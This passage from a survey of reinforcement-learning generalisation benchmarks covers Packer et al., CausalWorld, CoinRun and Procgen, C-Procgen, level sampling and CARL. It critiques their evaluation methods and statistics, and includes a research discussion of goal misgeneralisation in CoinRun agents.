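The averages also depend heavily on single tasks. PPO without memory scored 0% on Pendulum's Default version, although it succeeded at least 85% of the time on the Default versions of the other five tasks. Leaving Pendulum out raises PPO's extrapolation average from 48% to 58%, and EPOpt with PPO then averages 60%. Nearly all of EPOpt's apparent extrapolation advantage over plain PPO therefore comes from Pendulum, which PPO failed to learn. EPOpt helped PPO on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the three tasks with continuous actions, and gave little or no benefit on the others. Packer and colleagues suspected that continuous actions were important to EPOpt's success.

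On MountainCar, PPO scored 90% for extrapolation and 84% for interpolation, although extrapolation was supposed to be harder. Packer and colleagues mapped the results across force and mass and found that much of the Extreme version consisted of strong pushes, which get the car up the hill quickly. On cart-pole, A2C scored 100% for interpolation without any memory, so an adaptive method could not improve on that score.

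In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) tested a better recurrent agent on Hopper and HalfCheetah, using the same parameter ranges and success-rate measure as before. They replaced A2C and PPO with TD3, which reuses old experience, and gave the policy and the reward estimate separate memories. On Hopper, their agent matched EPOpt with PPO in interpolation and beat it in extrapolation. Shortening the stretches of experience used in training from 64 steps to 5 raised the agent's extrapolation success from 29% to 42%.

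This undermines the earlier evidence against memory, although the change of algorithm may account for part of the result. Ni and colleagues also chose their agent's design by its results on the same benchmark. A comparison agent that saw the true features did about as well as their recurrent agent in Hopper extrapolation, but it used settings chosen for the recurrent agent, and Ni and colleagues expected separate tuning to improve it.

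The 2018 experiments best support a more modest conclusion, that agents trained on Default usually did much worse in Random contexts, while agents trained on Random with ordinary algorithms often did well there. Training on varied contexts also changed how the robots moved. HalfCheetah agents trained on Random or Extreme leaned forward as they ran, and those trained on the harder settings took shorter, stiffer steps. They were slower but less likely to fall.

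### Choosing algorithms by training return

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether an algorithm's training return reliably predicts its test return, using five simulated control tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. If it did, separate test contexts would matter less for choosing between algorithms. They distinguished noise, which changes at every step, from changes of context, such as a heavier body or a steady wind, which last for a whole episode. They scored each policy by adding up its test returns over increasing amounts of noise or increasingly varied contexts.

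For a two-legged walking robot, training and test scores rose together at first, but the test score fell as training continued. Zhao and colleagues then compared seven variants of PPO, with changes such as a smaller network or a bonus for more random actions. For each task, they correlated the variants' training returns with their scores under observation noise, action noise, environment noise and changed contexts. Eighteen of the 20 correlations were negative, and the strongest was −0.95. They concluded that researchers who choose the algorithm with the highest training return will often pick the least robust one.

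Seven variants are too few to establish this. With seven points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only three of the 20 are, all for noise in observations or actions. For changed contexts, the correlations run from −0.63 to +0.32, so training return predicted performance poorly there, but the data don't show a reliable negative relationship. Packer and colleagues' Hopper results are similarly suggestive. PPO scored 86% on Default against 59% for EPOpt with PPO, but 10% against 21% in extrapolation, and the results in both comparisons varied widely between runs.

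In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training across many contexts raised PPO's average score under changed contexts on all five tasks. The score rose by 6% for the walking robot and doubled for HalfCheetah.

### CausalWorld and changes to one variable

Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020) built *CausalWorld* to test which changes an agent can handle, as well as how much its score falls overall. The benchmark simulates a three-fingered robot that moves blocks to fill a goal shape, which may be a single block at a marked place, a tower or a more complicated structure. The score is the fraction of the goal shape's volume that the blocks fill, so it has the same meaning for every shape.

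The simulator exposes the physical properties of the blocks, floor and robot, as well as the colours, starting positions and goal. For each variable, Ahmed and colleagues defined two separate sets of values, space A for training and in-distribution tests and space B for out-of-distribution tests. The table gives some of these values in the simulator's units.

| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
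| Strength of gravity | 7–10 | 4–7 |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Block mass | 0.015–0.045 | 0.045–0.1 |
| Length of each block side | 0.055–0.075 | 0.075–0.095 |
| Each colour component | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 |
| Goal height when lifting a block | 0.08–0.20 | 0.20–0.25 |

Packer and colleagues put Extreme values on both sides of the training range, but for the variables in this table, space B lies on only one side. Its blocks are always heavier and larger than the training blocks, so a test in B doesn't measure performance on lighter or smaller ones. The two spaces also meet at their boundaries, so B includes values just outside the training range as well as distant ones.

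Researchers can draw every variable from B at once, or move one variable to B and keep the rest in A. Ahmed and colleagues call such a change an *intervention*, a term from the study of causation for setting a variable directly. Suppose an agent fills 80% of the goal in training and 30% in a new random environment with heavier blocks, a rougher floor and different colours. Any of these changes could have caused the drop. If the researcher changes only the mass in the original environment, any consistent drop in the score must be due to mass. Researchers cannot isolate a variable in this way with a level seed.

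Tests that change only one variable can miss combined effects. A robot might cope with a heavier block or a rougher floor but not with both, so tests that change several variables are still necessary. CausalWorld allows these too, and it lets researchers change variables during an episode, whereas a contextual MDP keeps the context fixed within each episode.

### What the robot learned under three curricula

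Ahmed and colleagues trained agents to push a block, lift one, carry one over an obstacle and stack two. They used three training curricula. In curriculum 0, nothing varied between episodes. In curriculum 1, the goal's position and orientation varied within space A. In curriculum 2, all the variables changed every episode, again within A. They used three algorithms and trained each combination of task, curriculum and algorithm with five seeds, which made 180 agents. All of them needed a hand-designed reward that guided them towards the goal, because none made progress on the volume score alone.

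For each of the four tasks, the benchmark has 12 evaluation protocols. A protocol draws a chosen set of variables, such as block mass, block size, floor friction or goal position, from a specified space at the start of each episode. Everything else stays at its default. The agent's score is the fraction of the goal filled at the end of the episode, averaged over 200 episodes. These are the main findings for pushing:

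| Training | Default environment | New starting positions for the block, space A | New goal positions, space A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum 0 | succeeds | succeeds | does poorly |
| Curriculum 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Curriculum 2 | fails | fails | fails |

Curriculum 0 agents had always started with the block in the same place, yet they coped when it started elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the robot having pushed the block to many positions while exploring. The goal never moved during that training, so the agents had no comparable experience of new goals. A benchmark's list of training contexts can therefore understate how much variety an agent has seen.

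Under curriculum 2, the agents learned almost nothing useful, even though PPO trained for 100 million steps. In the control tasks, random variation was usually harmless or helpful. Packer and colleagues varied only two or three features there and kept the goal fixed, while curriculum 2 varied the goal and all the other variables together.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more training, or that there may be no single strategy that works in every context for an agent that cannot see the varied features. Training a second group that received the feature values would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, and Benjamins and colleagues later designed CARL to make such comparisons easy. Task difficulty also matters, since no algorithm learned to stack two blocks under any curriculum. Scores below 0.5 indicated that the agents had only pushed the lower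 block into place.

*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses CausalWorld's 12 protocols and two spaces to evaluate a new training method. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) studies how interventions and the order of training affect the transfer of skills. It reports no known earlier work that used the benchmark mainly for this purpose.

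## Levels generated from random seeds: CoinRun and Procgen

CausalWorld lets researchers set a scene's properties one at a time, but OpenAI's CoinRun and Procgen benchmarks give them only a level seed, the random number a program uses to build the whole level.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. The agent sees the game as a small colour image. Hitting an obstacle or a monster ends the episode, and the coin is the only source of reward.

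The level seed sets the starting point of a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a repeatable sequence of random-looking numbers. CoinRun's level builder uses these numbers to choose first a difficulty from 1 to 3 and then, partly based on the difficulty, the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, but the seed only identifies the sequence of numbers, so the only way to find out what a level contains is to build it.

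### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, where nearly every episode used a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the test is in-distribution. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN.

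| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of the test levels. The deeper network did better only with more training levels. At 4,000, the gap between its training and test success rates was about 2 percentage points, while the small network's was still 12. The number of levels needed to generalize therefore depends on the agent, and it also varies a lot between games. In a maze task from the same paper, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and they needed about 64,000 training mazes to reduce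 the gap to one percentage point.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting from other branches of machine learning, such as penalising large network weights or covering random patches of the image. All of them improved test results with 500 training levels, but adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them.

### Sixteen games

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) added 15 games to CoinRun because one game is a narrow basis for general conclusions. They called the collection Procgen. In Leaper, a frog crosses lanes of traffic and then a river on floating logs. In Heist, the agent collects coloured keys to open locks in a maze, and in Miner it digs for diamonds under falling boulders. All 16 games use the same image size and the same 15 actions, so one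 training program can run them all.

The standard protocol has two versions. In hard mode, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, and in easy mode on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The test uses the full distribution of levels. To combine games with different reward scales, Cobbe and colleagues normalise each return R as

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_min is the return of a policy trained with its observations blanked out. R_max is the highest possible return where that is easy to work out, and otherwise an estimate. For two games, R_max is the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an agent that solves 80% of levels has a normalised score of 0.6.

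The value of 5 also means that an agent that sees nothing can get the coin in about half the levels, because the coin is always in the same direction.

Using PPO, the standard algorithm from the control experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set was large enough, which they attributed to the mix of easy and hard levels acting as a natural curriculum. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in older video-game benchmarks. Those agents played the first several levels competently, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

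### Procgen results in 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, though not always to measure generalisation. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the usual easy-mode split, with levels 0 to 199 for training and levels from 200 onwards for testing. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 100 easy and 100 hard levels and scores them on those same 200, so its scores measure how well agents learned their training levels and aren't comparable with results on new levels.

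Even with a standard split, scores depend on details that papers often leave out. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games and compared them with an agent that chooses actions at random. Keshari tested each PPO agent both by drawing actions from the policy's probabilities ("sampled") and by always taking the most likely action ("greedy"). The table shows average returns on new levels for five of the games.

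| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained network scores half as much as random play when it plays greedily and five times as much under the other rule. Greedy play may get stuck repeating a move that fails, where random play would eventually reach the goal by chance, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. Greedy play scores higher in FruitBot, so no fixed correction converts scores under one rule into scores under the other.

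The gap between training and test returns means little without a reference point, as results on Heist show. After 8 million steps, the agents did no better than chance on new levels. Extending training to 25 million steps raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not change their return on new levels. The normalised scale does not reveal this kind of failure directly, because random play does not score zero on it. In CoinRun, for example, random play scores −0.34.

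These runs used about a third of the usual easy-mode training budget, and policies normally become more deterministic with training, so the two rules may differ less in fully trained agents. The reporting problem is widespread, however. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested on new levels, and all eleven sampled their actions, but in nine the evaluation code did not explicitly specify sampling. Six reported a running average over episodes played by successive versions of the policy, which does not measure the performance of any single trained agent.

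### The coin that moved

An agent can pass Procgen's test on new levels and still have learned the wrong task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual place against the wall at the right end. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot.

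The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent stays competent in the new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

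A simple success rate understates the problem, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with the same number of levels and steps. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent, used to judge how often this happens by accident, got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues similarly measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and their agents also did slightly better than that baseline.

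The agents might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. PPO also trains a second output that estimates future reward, and this estimate peaked just before the wall. In 950 images from different stages of a level, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the estimate. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, the reward estimate depended on the agent's location, and neither depended on the coin.

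Agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels, or 2,000 of 100,000, and larger shares helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, it loses less than 1% of the total training reward by ignoring the coin in those levels, but this small difference was enough to change what the agents learned.

Once some training levels have randomly placed coins, though, the test no longer uses an unfamiliar kind of level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence of generalisation, from a replication that placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where they had never seen one.

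A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on Procgen's maze game, where a mouse looks for cheese, with the cheese always in the top right corner. The agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Letting the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner during training helped, but location continued to influence the agents until the region was quite large.

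Two other variants involved features besides position. In one, agents trained to reach a yellow line were tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is debatable whether this is a mistake, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The other was an adapted version of Heist in which agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

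### Why new seeds could not reveal it

CoinRun's generator puts the coin at the right end of the level for every seed. An agent that learned to get the coin and one that learned to run to the right end would earn the same reward in every training and test level, so testing on new seeds cannot distinguish them, however many seeds are held out. Adding training levels does not help either. With 16,000 training levels, the deeper network in the 2018 experiments solved 98% of both training and test levels, and the gap would have been the same near-zero size whichever goal it had learned.

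Coin position is a context feature that the designers held at one value. A split by seed tests the features they chose to randomise, while a split by coin position changes the fixed one and still uses the generator's varied layouts and obstacles. The drop in score can then be attributed to the change in coin position, as in CausalWorld's tests of a single variable. The researchers also have to record how agents fail, since a low score alone does not distinguish an agent that ran past the coin from one that fell into a pit.

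Someone still has to suspect that coin position matters. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game's code to move the coin, because they couldn't move it by changing the seed.

### Recovering the hidden features

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) modifies Procgen's code to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games. Researchers can set the number of sections in a level, the agent's speed or how much of the map it sees, and can use different values in games running in parallel. They can also let the generator set the values as before and then read them, so that the context of each generated level is known.

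Each game step takes only about 10% longer. Reading a context takes about a fifth as long as an original step and setting one takes two-thirds as long, but a program normally does either just once per episode.

Tan and colleagues use difficulty as their main example of why this is needed. Procgen's only other control is the choice between easy and hard mode, and some easy-mode levels are harder than some hard-mode ones. However, C-Procgen has no evaluation protocol. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that studies with different settings will be hard to compare.

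Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, used C-Procgen to label levels of Leaper. They identified four features that should make the game harder: maximum car speed, maximum log speed, number of road lanes and number of water lanes. They generated 300 training levels, read the four values for each, and divided each feature into three grades, which gives 3⁴ = 81 groups. Training starts with the easiest group and, when the agent solves a level, moves to a group that is one grade harder in one feature.

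On 100 new levels, agents trained this way solved 66% (standard error 4 points, over five runs), while agents trained on randomly drawn levels solved 57% (standard error 13 points). The difference is smaller than the uncertainty, so the result is encouraging but does not establish that the labels helped. Liu and Chen also assumed, without measuring it, that each feature makes the game harder.

They used the features only to order the training, and reported a single average for the test. With the same labels, they could have reported whether agents fail because of fast cars or wide rivers. They could also have tested unusual combinations of features, but a test of combinatorial interpolation would require using C-Procgen to set the features as well as read them. Leaper's generator links the two lane counts, so levels with many road lanes tend to have many water lanes too, and a level with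 a wide road and a narrow river is rare among random seeds. The 300 levels are also spread over 81 groups, which leaves fewer than four per group on average.

### Choosing which levels to train on

Researchers who use only seeds can still influence what an agent learns by changing how often it trains on each level. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways this choice can go wrong.

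The first is memorisation. Suppose an agent in a maze sees only the squares next to it, and one training maze has a shortcut. The agent can learn to recognise that maze from its first view and follow a memorised route. In a new maze that starts with the same view, it will take the same route and fail. Garcin and colleagues measure this tendency by the *mutual information* between the agent's internal state and the identity of the level, roughly how much the one reveals about the other. They build on an earlier theorem that bounds the generalisation gap:

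Gap ≤ √(2D² × MI / n),

where n is the number of training levels, MI is the mutual information, and expected returns lie between −D/2 and D/2. The bound falls when the agent trains on more levels or when it encodes less about which one it is in.

Prioritised level replay, an existing method, reduces this information. It favours levels where the agent's estimate of future reward is still inaccurate. An agent that recognises a level can predict its return precisely, so a very accurate estimate may be a sign of memorisation, and the method shows that level less often. On all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each, it shrank the gap by improving test scores more than training scores. Selecting levels directly for low mutual information shrank the gap further but hurt training so much that the agents were worse overall. In Liu and Chen's Leaper results, however, agents trained with prioritised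 replay solved 45% of new levels, against 57% for agents trained on levels chosen at random. The errors are again large.

The second danger is that when a method generates new training levels, which should reduce memorisation, those levels may belong to a different task. Garcin and colleagues could not study this in Procgen, whose level generation they call "both uncontrollable and unobservable", so they used Minigrid, a simple grid world in which researchers can place every object. In their target task, green moss tends to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. They started from 512 such levels. Methods that generated more levels without regard to this pattern produced agents that did well on the generated levels but badly on the target ones.

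The usual generalisation gap did not reveal the problem, because these agents did badly on both the original training levels and the test levels. Garcin and colleagues therefore proposed an *over-generalisation gap*, the return on the levels the method chose minus the return on the original training levels. Their method trains a second network to imitate the 512 levels and blends pairs of them into new ones, which mostly preserves the link between moss and goal. It achieved 1.25 times the return of the next best method on new target levels, and solved more than twice as many levels on a map nine times the size. This evidence comes from one grid world and three training runs.

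Selecting training levels can also help against goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the cheese-in-the-corner task again, with a small share of training levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Some of its methods favour levels with high *regret*, the best achievable return minus the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the informative levels come up more often. In one set of experiments, the informative levels placed the cheese only within a square around the corner. Agents trained with random sampling got low returns on fully random cheese positions for every size of square, while the regret-based methods corrected the goal in some cases. Replaying existing levels in this way requires at least a few informative ones, and standard CoinRun has none.

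### The case for seeds

A generator can produce more variety than anyone is likely to specify by hand. Kirk and colleagues think procedural generation is often the only good way to get many different layouts and arrangements of objects, so they expect future benchmarks to need it. The moved-coin experiment also relied on it, because without 100,000 varied levels the agents might not have learned to run and jump well enough for anyone to notice that they had the wrong goal.

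Procgen also needs little computing power. It runs thousands of steps per second on one processor core, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that training in easy mode takes about 3 hours per game on a GPU, or 48 hours for all 16 games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the report on a competition that used Procgen, cites this as an advantage. A range of seeds is easy to copy because two research groups that train on levels 0 to 199 in easy mode use the same levels without having to agree on 200 parameters.

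Finally, seeds make it harder to tailor a method to the test. If a benchmark announces that friction will vary, a researcher can randomise friction in training or build a friction estimator into the agent, and the score may then reveal little about how the agent handles features that nobody named. This resembles the environment overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues warned about. Procgen offers researchers fewer such targets, but they do know that its games vary in appearance. Kirk and colleagues list several methods that alter the colours or textures of training images, or blend images, and that improved scores on CoinRun or Procgen.

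## A library of classic tasks with adjustable features: CARL

Langosco and colleagues had to modify CoinRun's code to move the coin. CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning) makes such changes much easier. It lets researchers set gravity, mass, length and other features in tasks they already use, such as cart-pole.

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) built the CARL library partly because researchers kept modifying the cart-pole task by hand, each using different pole lengths, which made their results hard to compare. They also thought that generated levels test an agent's vision more than its ability to generalise. In Procgen's maze game, the agent has to find the walls and the cheese in an image before it can plan a route, so it may score badly because it fails to recognise them. Most CARL tasks avoid this problem by giving the agent the state as a list of numbers.

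| Family | Tasks | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar, Acrobot | gravity, pole length, time between actions |
| Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine | BipedalWalker, LunarLander, VehicleRacing | engine power, leg width, type of vehicle |
| Brax, Google's robot simulator | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Fetch, Grasp, UR5e | joint stiffness, torso mass, distance to target |
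| DeepMind Control Suite | Finger, Fish, Quadruped, Walker | viscosity, wind, friction |
| Super Mario | levels from a trained generator | level layout, Mario's inertia |
| RNA design | sequences that should fold into a target shape | data set, target structure |

In the 2023 version of *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins and colleagues count 20 environments, including two versions of MountainCar. The state ranges from two numbers in MountainCar to 299 in Humanoid, while VehicleRacing and Mario provide only images.

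The CARL paper reports 145 context features, of which 91% are continuous, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% (about six) affect the reward. CARL is therefore mainly useful for testing changes in dynamics, and much less useful for testing changes of goal. The paper's tables contain more entries than this total, 191. The 2021 version had 131 features, and the 14 added since then match a list shared by Walker, Quadruped and Fish, so the total of 145 apparently includes that list only once.

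### Setting up contexts

A context in CARL is a list of feature names and values. In an example from the user guide, *The CARL Environment*, a user trains on two cart-poles by copying the default context, changing the copy's pole length from 0.5 to 1 and passing both contexts to the environment. Features that the user leaves out keep their default values. At the start of each episode, CARL moves to the next context in the set, in a fixed rotation unless the user chooses another order. The agent is then tested on a second set of contexts.

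The user also chooses whether the agent observes no context features, all of them, a few named ones, or only those that vary across the set of contexts. Researchers can therefore train agents that observe the features and agents that don't on the same contexts. They can also compare the estimates of an agent that infers the context with the true values.

CARL's default for whether the agent sees the context has changed between versions. The user guide describes the context as visible by default, but the code of version 0.2.0, in *Source code for carl.envs.carl_env*, hides it. The current interface, described in *carl.envs.carl_env*, shows the agent every context feature by default. If a paper reports only "CARL with default settings", readers need the version number to know whether its agents could see the context.

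CARL 0.2.0 can also add random noise to context features, but it does so before the simulator uses them, so the agent still receives the same values that govern the simulation. Imitating a faulty sensor, which Benjamins and colleagues suggest as a research topic, would require adding noise only to the values the agent receives.

Each feature has bounds intended to keep the task meaningful. For example, gravity that pulls upwards could carry a robot away from its target. But many of the bounds are very wide. In CartPole, the pole can be from a tenth to ten times its default length, and gravity has no upper limit. Researchers still have to choose and report their own ranges, which vary even within the 2023 paper. One CartPole experiment uses pole lengths from 0.25 to 0.75, and another uses 0.1 to 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2 times the default). A LunarLander experiment uses gravity as high as 22, although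 the paper's table gives a limit of 20.

CARL remains available, but its development is slow. The package page for *CARL* lists version 1.1.1, from June 2025, still the latest release in October 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *carl-bench*, an automated record of the project's activity, shows 30 code changes in one recent year, out of about 2,000 in total, and 123 downloads in one month. The developers recommend Python 3.9 on Linux, and the RNA and Mario tasks run only on Linux. Version 1.0.0 overhauled the interface, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of carl-bench*, so code written for earlier versions may need rewriting. The same research group recommends CARL as a starting point in *Contextual RL*, part of the documentation for its newer training library, Mighty.

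### Changing one feature of a pendulum

Benjamins and colleagues began with Pendulum, a task that standard algorithms had solved years earlier. A motor has to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions, to train a blind agent with every feature at its default value. They then multiplied one feature at a time by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, and ran ten test episodes at each value.

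Two features, the maximum starting angle and the maximum starting speed, made almost no difference. By default the pendulum can start at any angle, so raising the limit adds no new positions, and the starting speed stays small compared with the speeds the pendulum reaches while swinging. Features like these can make an agent look robust if researchers average its scores over every feature.

The agent did much worse when Benjamins and colleagues changed gravity, the pendulum's length, its speed limit or the time between actions. They concluded that zero-shot generalisation could not compensate for changes in dynamics, but noted that even a perfect agent would earn less in some contexts and that extreme contexts may be impossible. The sweep didn't measure the best possible return, so its results can't separate a difficult context from a failure to generalise.

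The pendulum's equation makes it possible to separate them in some cases. At the default settings, gravity exerts a torque of up to 5 units, while Gymnasium limits the motor to 2. The agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth until it is moving fast enough to reach the top. On the steep part of the climb, where gravity is stronger than the motor, gravity removes about 9.17 units of energy and the motor can add at most 4.64. The pendulum therefore needs 4.53 units of its own when it enters that part. Its energy of motion is ω²/6, where ω is its speed in radians per second, so it needs a speed of at least

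ω = √(6 × 4.53) ≈ 5.2.

The default speed limit is 8. At 0.6 times the default, the limit is 4.8, which is too low for any policy to swing the pendulum up from the bottom. At 0.7 times, it is 5.6, which is enough. Benjamins and colleagues reported that the agent struggled below 0.7 and that the difficulty then fell abruptly, which is consistent with this calculation. The low returns below 0.7 are therefore poor evidence of a failure to generalise, since an agent trained in those contexts would also have failed whenever the pendulum started near the bottom.

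Very short pendulums also gave low returns, but here the cause was the agent's failure to generalise. At a tenth of the default length, gravity's torque is at most 0.5, so the motor can lift the pendulum directly and the task should be easier. But the same torque accelerates the pendulum 100 times as much, so the torques the agent learned to apply are far too large.

### The optimality gap

The *optimality gap* measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible return in each context. If R*(c) is the best expected return in context c and R(π, c) is the return of the agent's policy π, the gap is

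OG(π) = E[R*(c) − R(π, c)], with c drawn from the test distribution.

Suppose an agent moves to a context in which even a perfect policy earns half as much:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Agent's return | 180 | 95 | −85 |
| Optimality gap | 20 | 5 | −15 |

The agent's return drops by 85 because context 2 is harder, although the drop alone could suggest poor generalisation. The agent is closer to the best possible return in context 2 than in context 1. If the best possible return had stayed at 200, the agent would have fallen 105 short of it in context 2, and the whole drop would have been the agent's failure.

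Benjamins and colleagues changed their definition of the gap between versions of their paper. In 2022 they compared the best return in every context with the average return of the best single policy available, which measures how much agents of a given kind must lose. The 2023 definition above measures the loss of one particular agent. In the three-context example from the theorem on optimal policies, a context-aware policy earns 10, the best blind policy averages 7, and a blind policy that always takes the first action averages 4. The 2022 gap for blind policies is therefore 3. The 2023 gap for the policy that always takes the first action is 6, of which 3 points come from not seeing the context and 3 from not being the best blind policy.

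The gap does not remove differences in reward scale, so a context with larger rewards can dominate the average. Dividing by the best return helps in some tasks but not in Pendulum, where returns are negative and the best is close to zero.

Impossible contexts cause a different problem because every agent does equally badly in them, which makes the gap in each one zero. If an agent loses 50 points in each of 70 contexts and another 30 are impossible, its average gap is 35, and adding more impossible contexts would make the agent look even better.

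CARL's bounds allow such contexts. In CartPole, the update interval, which is the time between actions, can be as long as 0.2 seconds, ten times the default. The agent has to push left or right at every step, and with the default cart and pole, the cart-pole equation gives an angular acceleration of about 14.6 radians per second squared. After one 0.2-second step, the pole is turning at about 2.9 radians per second. During the next step it turns by 0.58 radians, or 33 degrees, which takes it past the 12-degree limit, so every episode ends on the second step whatever the agent does.

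### One general agent against 64 specialists

Researchers rarely know the best possible return, so Benjamins and colleagues estimated it with specialists, agents trained in a single context. They drew 64 CartPole pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 and trained one specialist on each. They also trained a general agent on all 64 lengths in rotation, without giving it the current length as input. Both used C51, an algorithm that estimates the full range of possible future rewards instead of just the average. A similar experiment on Pendulum used SAC and lengths between 1 and 2.2.

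In CartPole, the general agent scored at least 30 points less than the specialists by mean, median and the average of the middle half of scores. The gap in completed tasks was larger, with the general agent finishing about 40% fewer episodes. Benjamins and colleagues also reported in a blog post that it reached the threshold for solving the task on 40% fewer pole lengths. The general agent also did worse on Pendulum, but by a smaller margin.

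The experiment tested every agent only on the contexts it had trained on, so it measures how well one agent can learn many contexts, not how well it generalises to new ones. It also doesn't establish how much of the loss came from being unable to see the pole length, because the general agent also had to divide its training between 64 lengths. If it trained for as many steps as each specialist, it had only one sixty-fourth as much practice with each length.

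Practice may have mattered, because Packer and colleagues' blind A2C agent coped with varied cart-poles without any memory. Their ranges and success threshold may not match this experiment's, but their result makes it doubtful that the different poles required conflicting actions. A second general agent, trained on the same schedule but able to see the pole length, would have helped to settle this. If it had closed the gap, blindness would have been the likely cause, and if it had also fallen 30 points short, the training would have been the more likely cause.

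A specialist's return is an imperfect estimate of the best possible return because, as Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge, a specialist may not learn the best policy for its context. If the best possible return is 200, the specialist earns 170 and the general agent earns 180, the estimated gap is −10 when the true gap is 20. This error is most likely in contexts where an untrained agent rarely finds a reward. A general agent can learn the skill in an easier context and then use it in the hard one, while the specialist trains only in the hard one and never learns it. When a specialist fails, it is also unclear whether its context is impossible or just hard to learn.

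Researchers can reduce this error by training several specialists per context and using the best one, but they then have to test it on new episodes so that a lucky score doesn't inflate the estimate.

The number of specialist training runs grows quickly with the number of contexts. With ten random seeds, the number Benjamins and colleagues normally use, 64 contexts need 640 specialist runs, compared with ten for the general agent. Testing every combination of five values for each of four features would need 5⁴ = 625 contexts and 6,250 runs. Specialists are therefore practical mainly for small tasks, or for a sample of the test contexts in larger ones. A small sample makes the average gap less certain, because it depends on which contexts are included.

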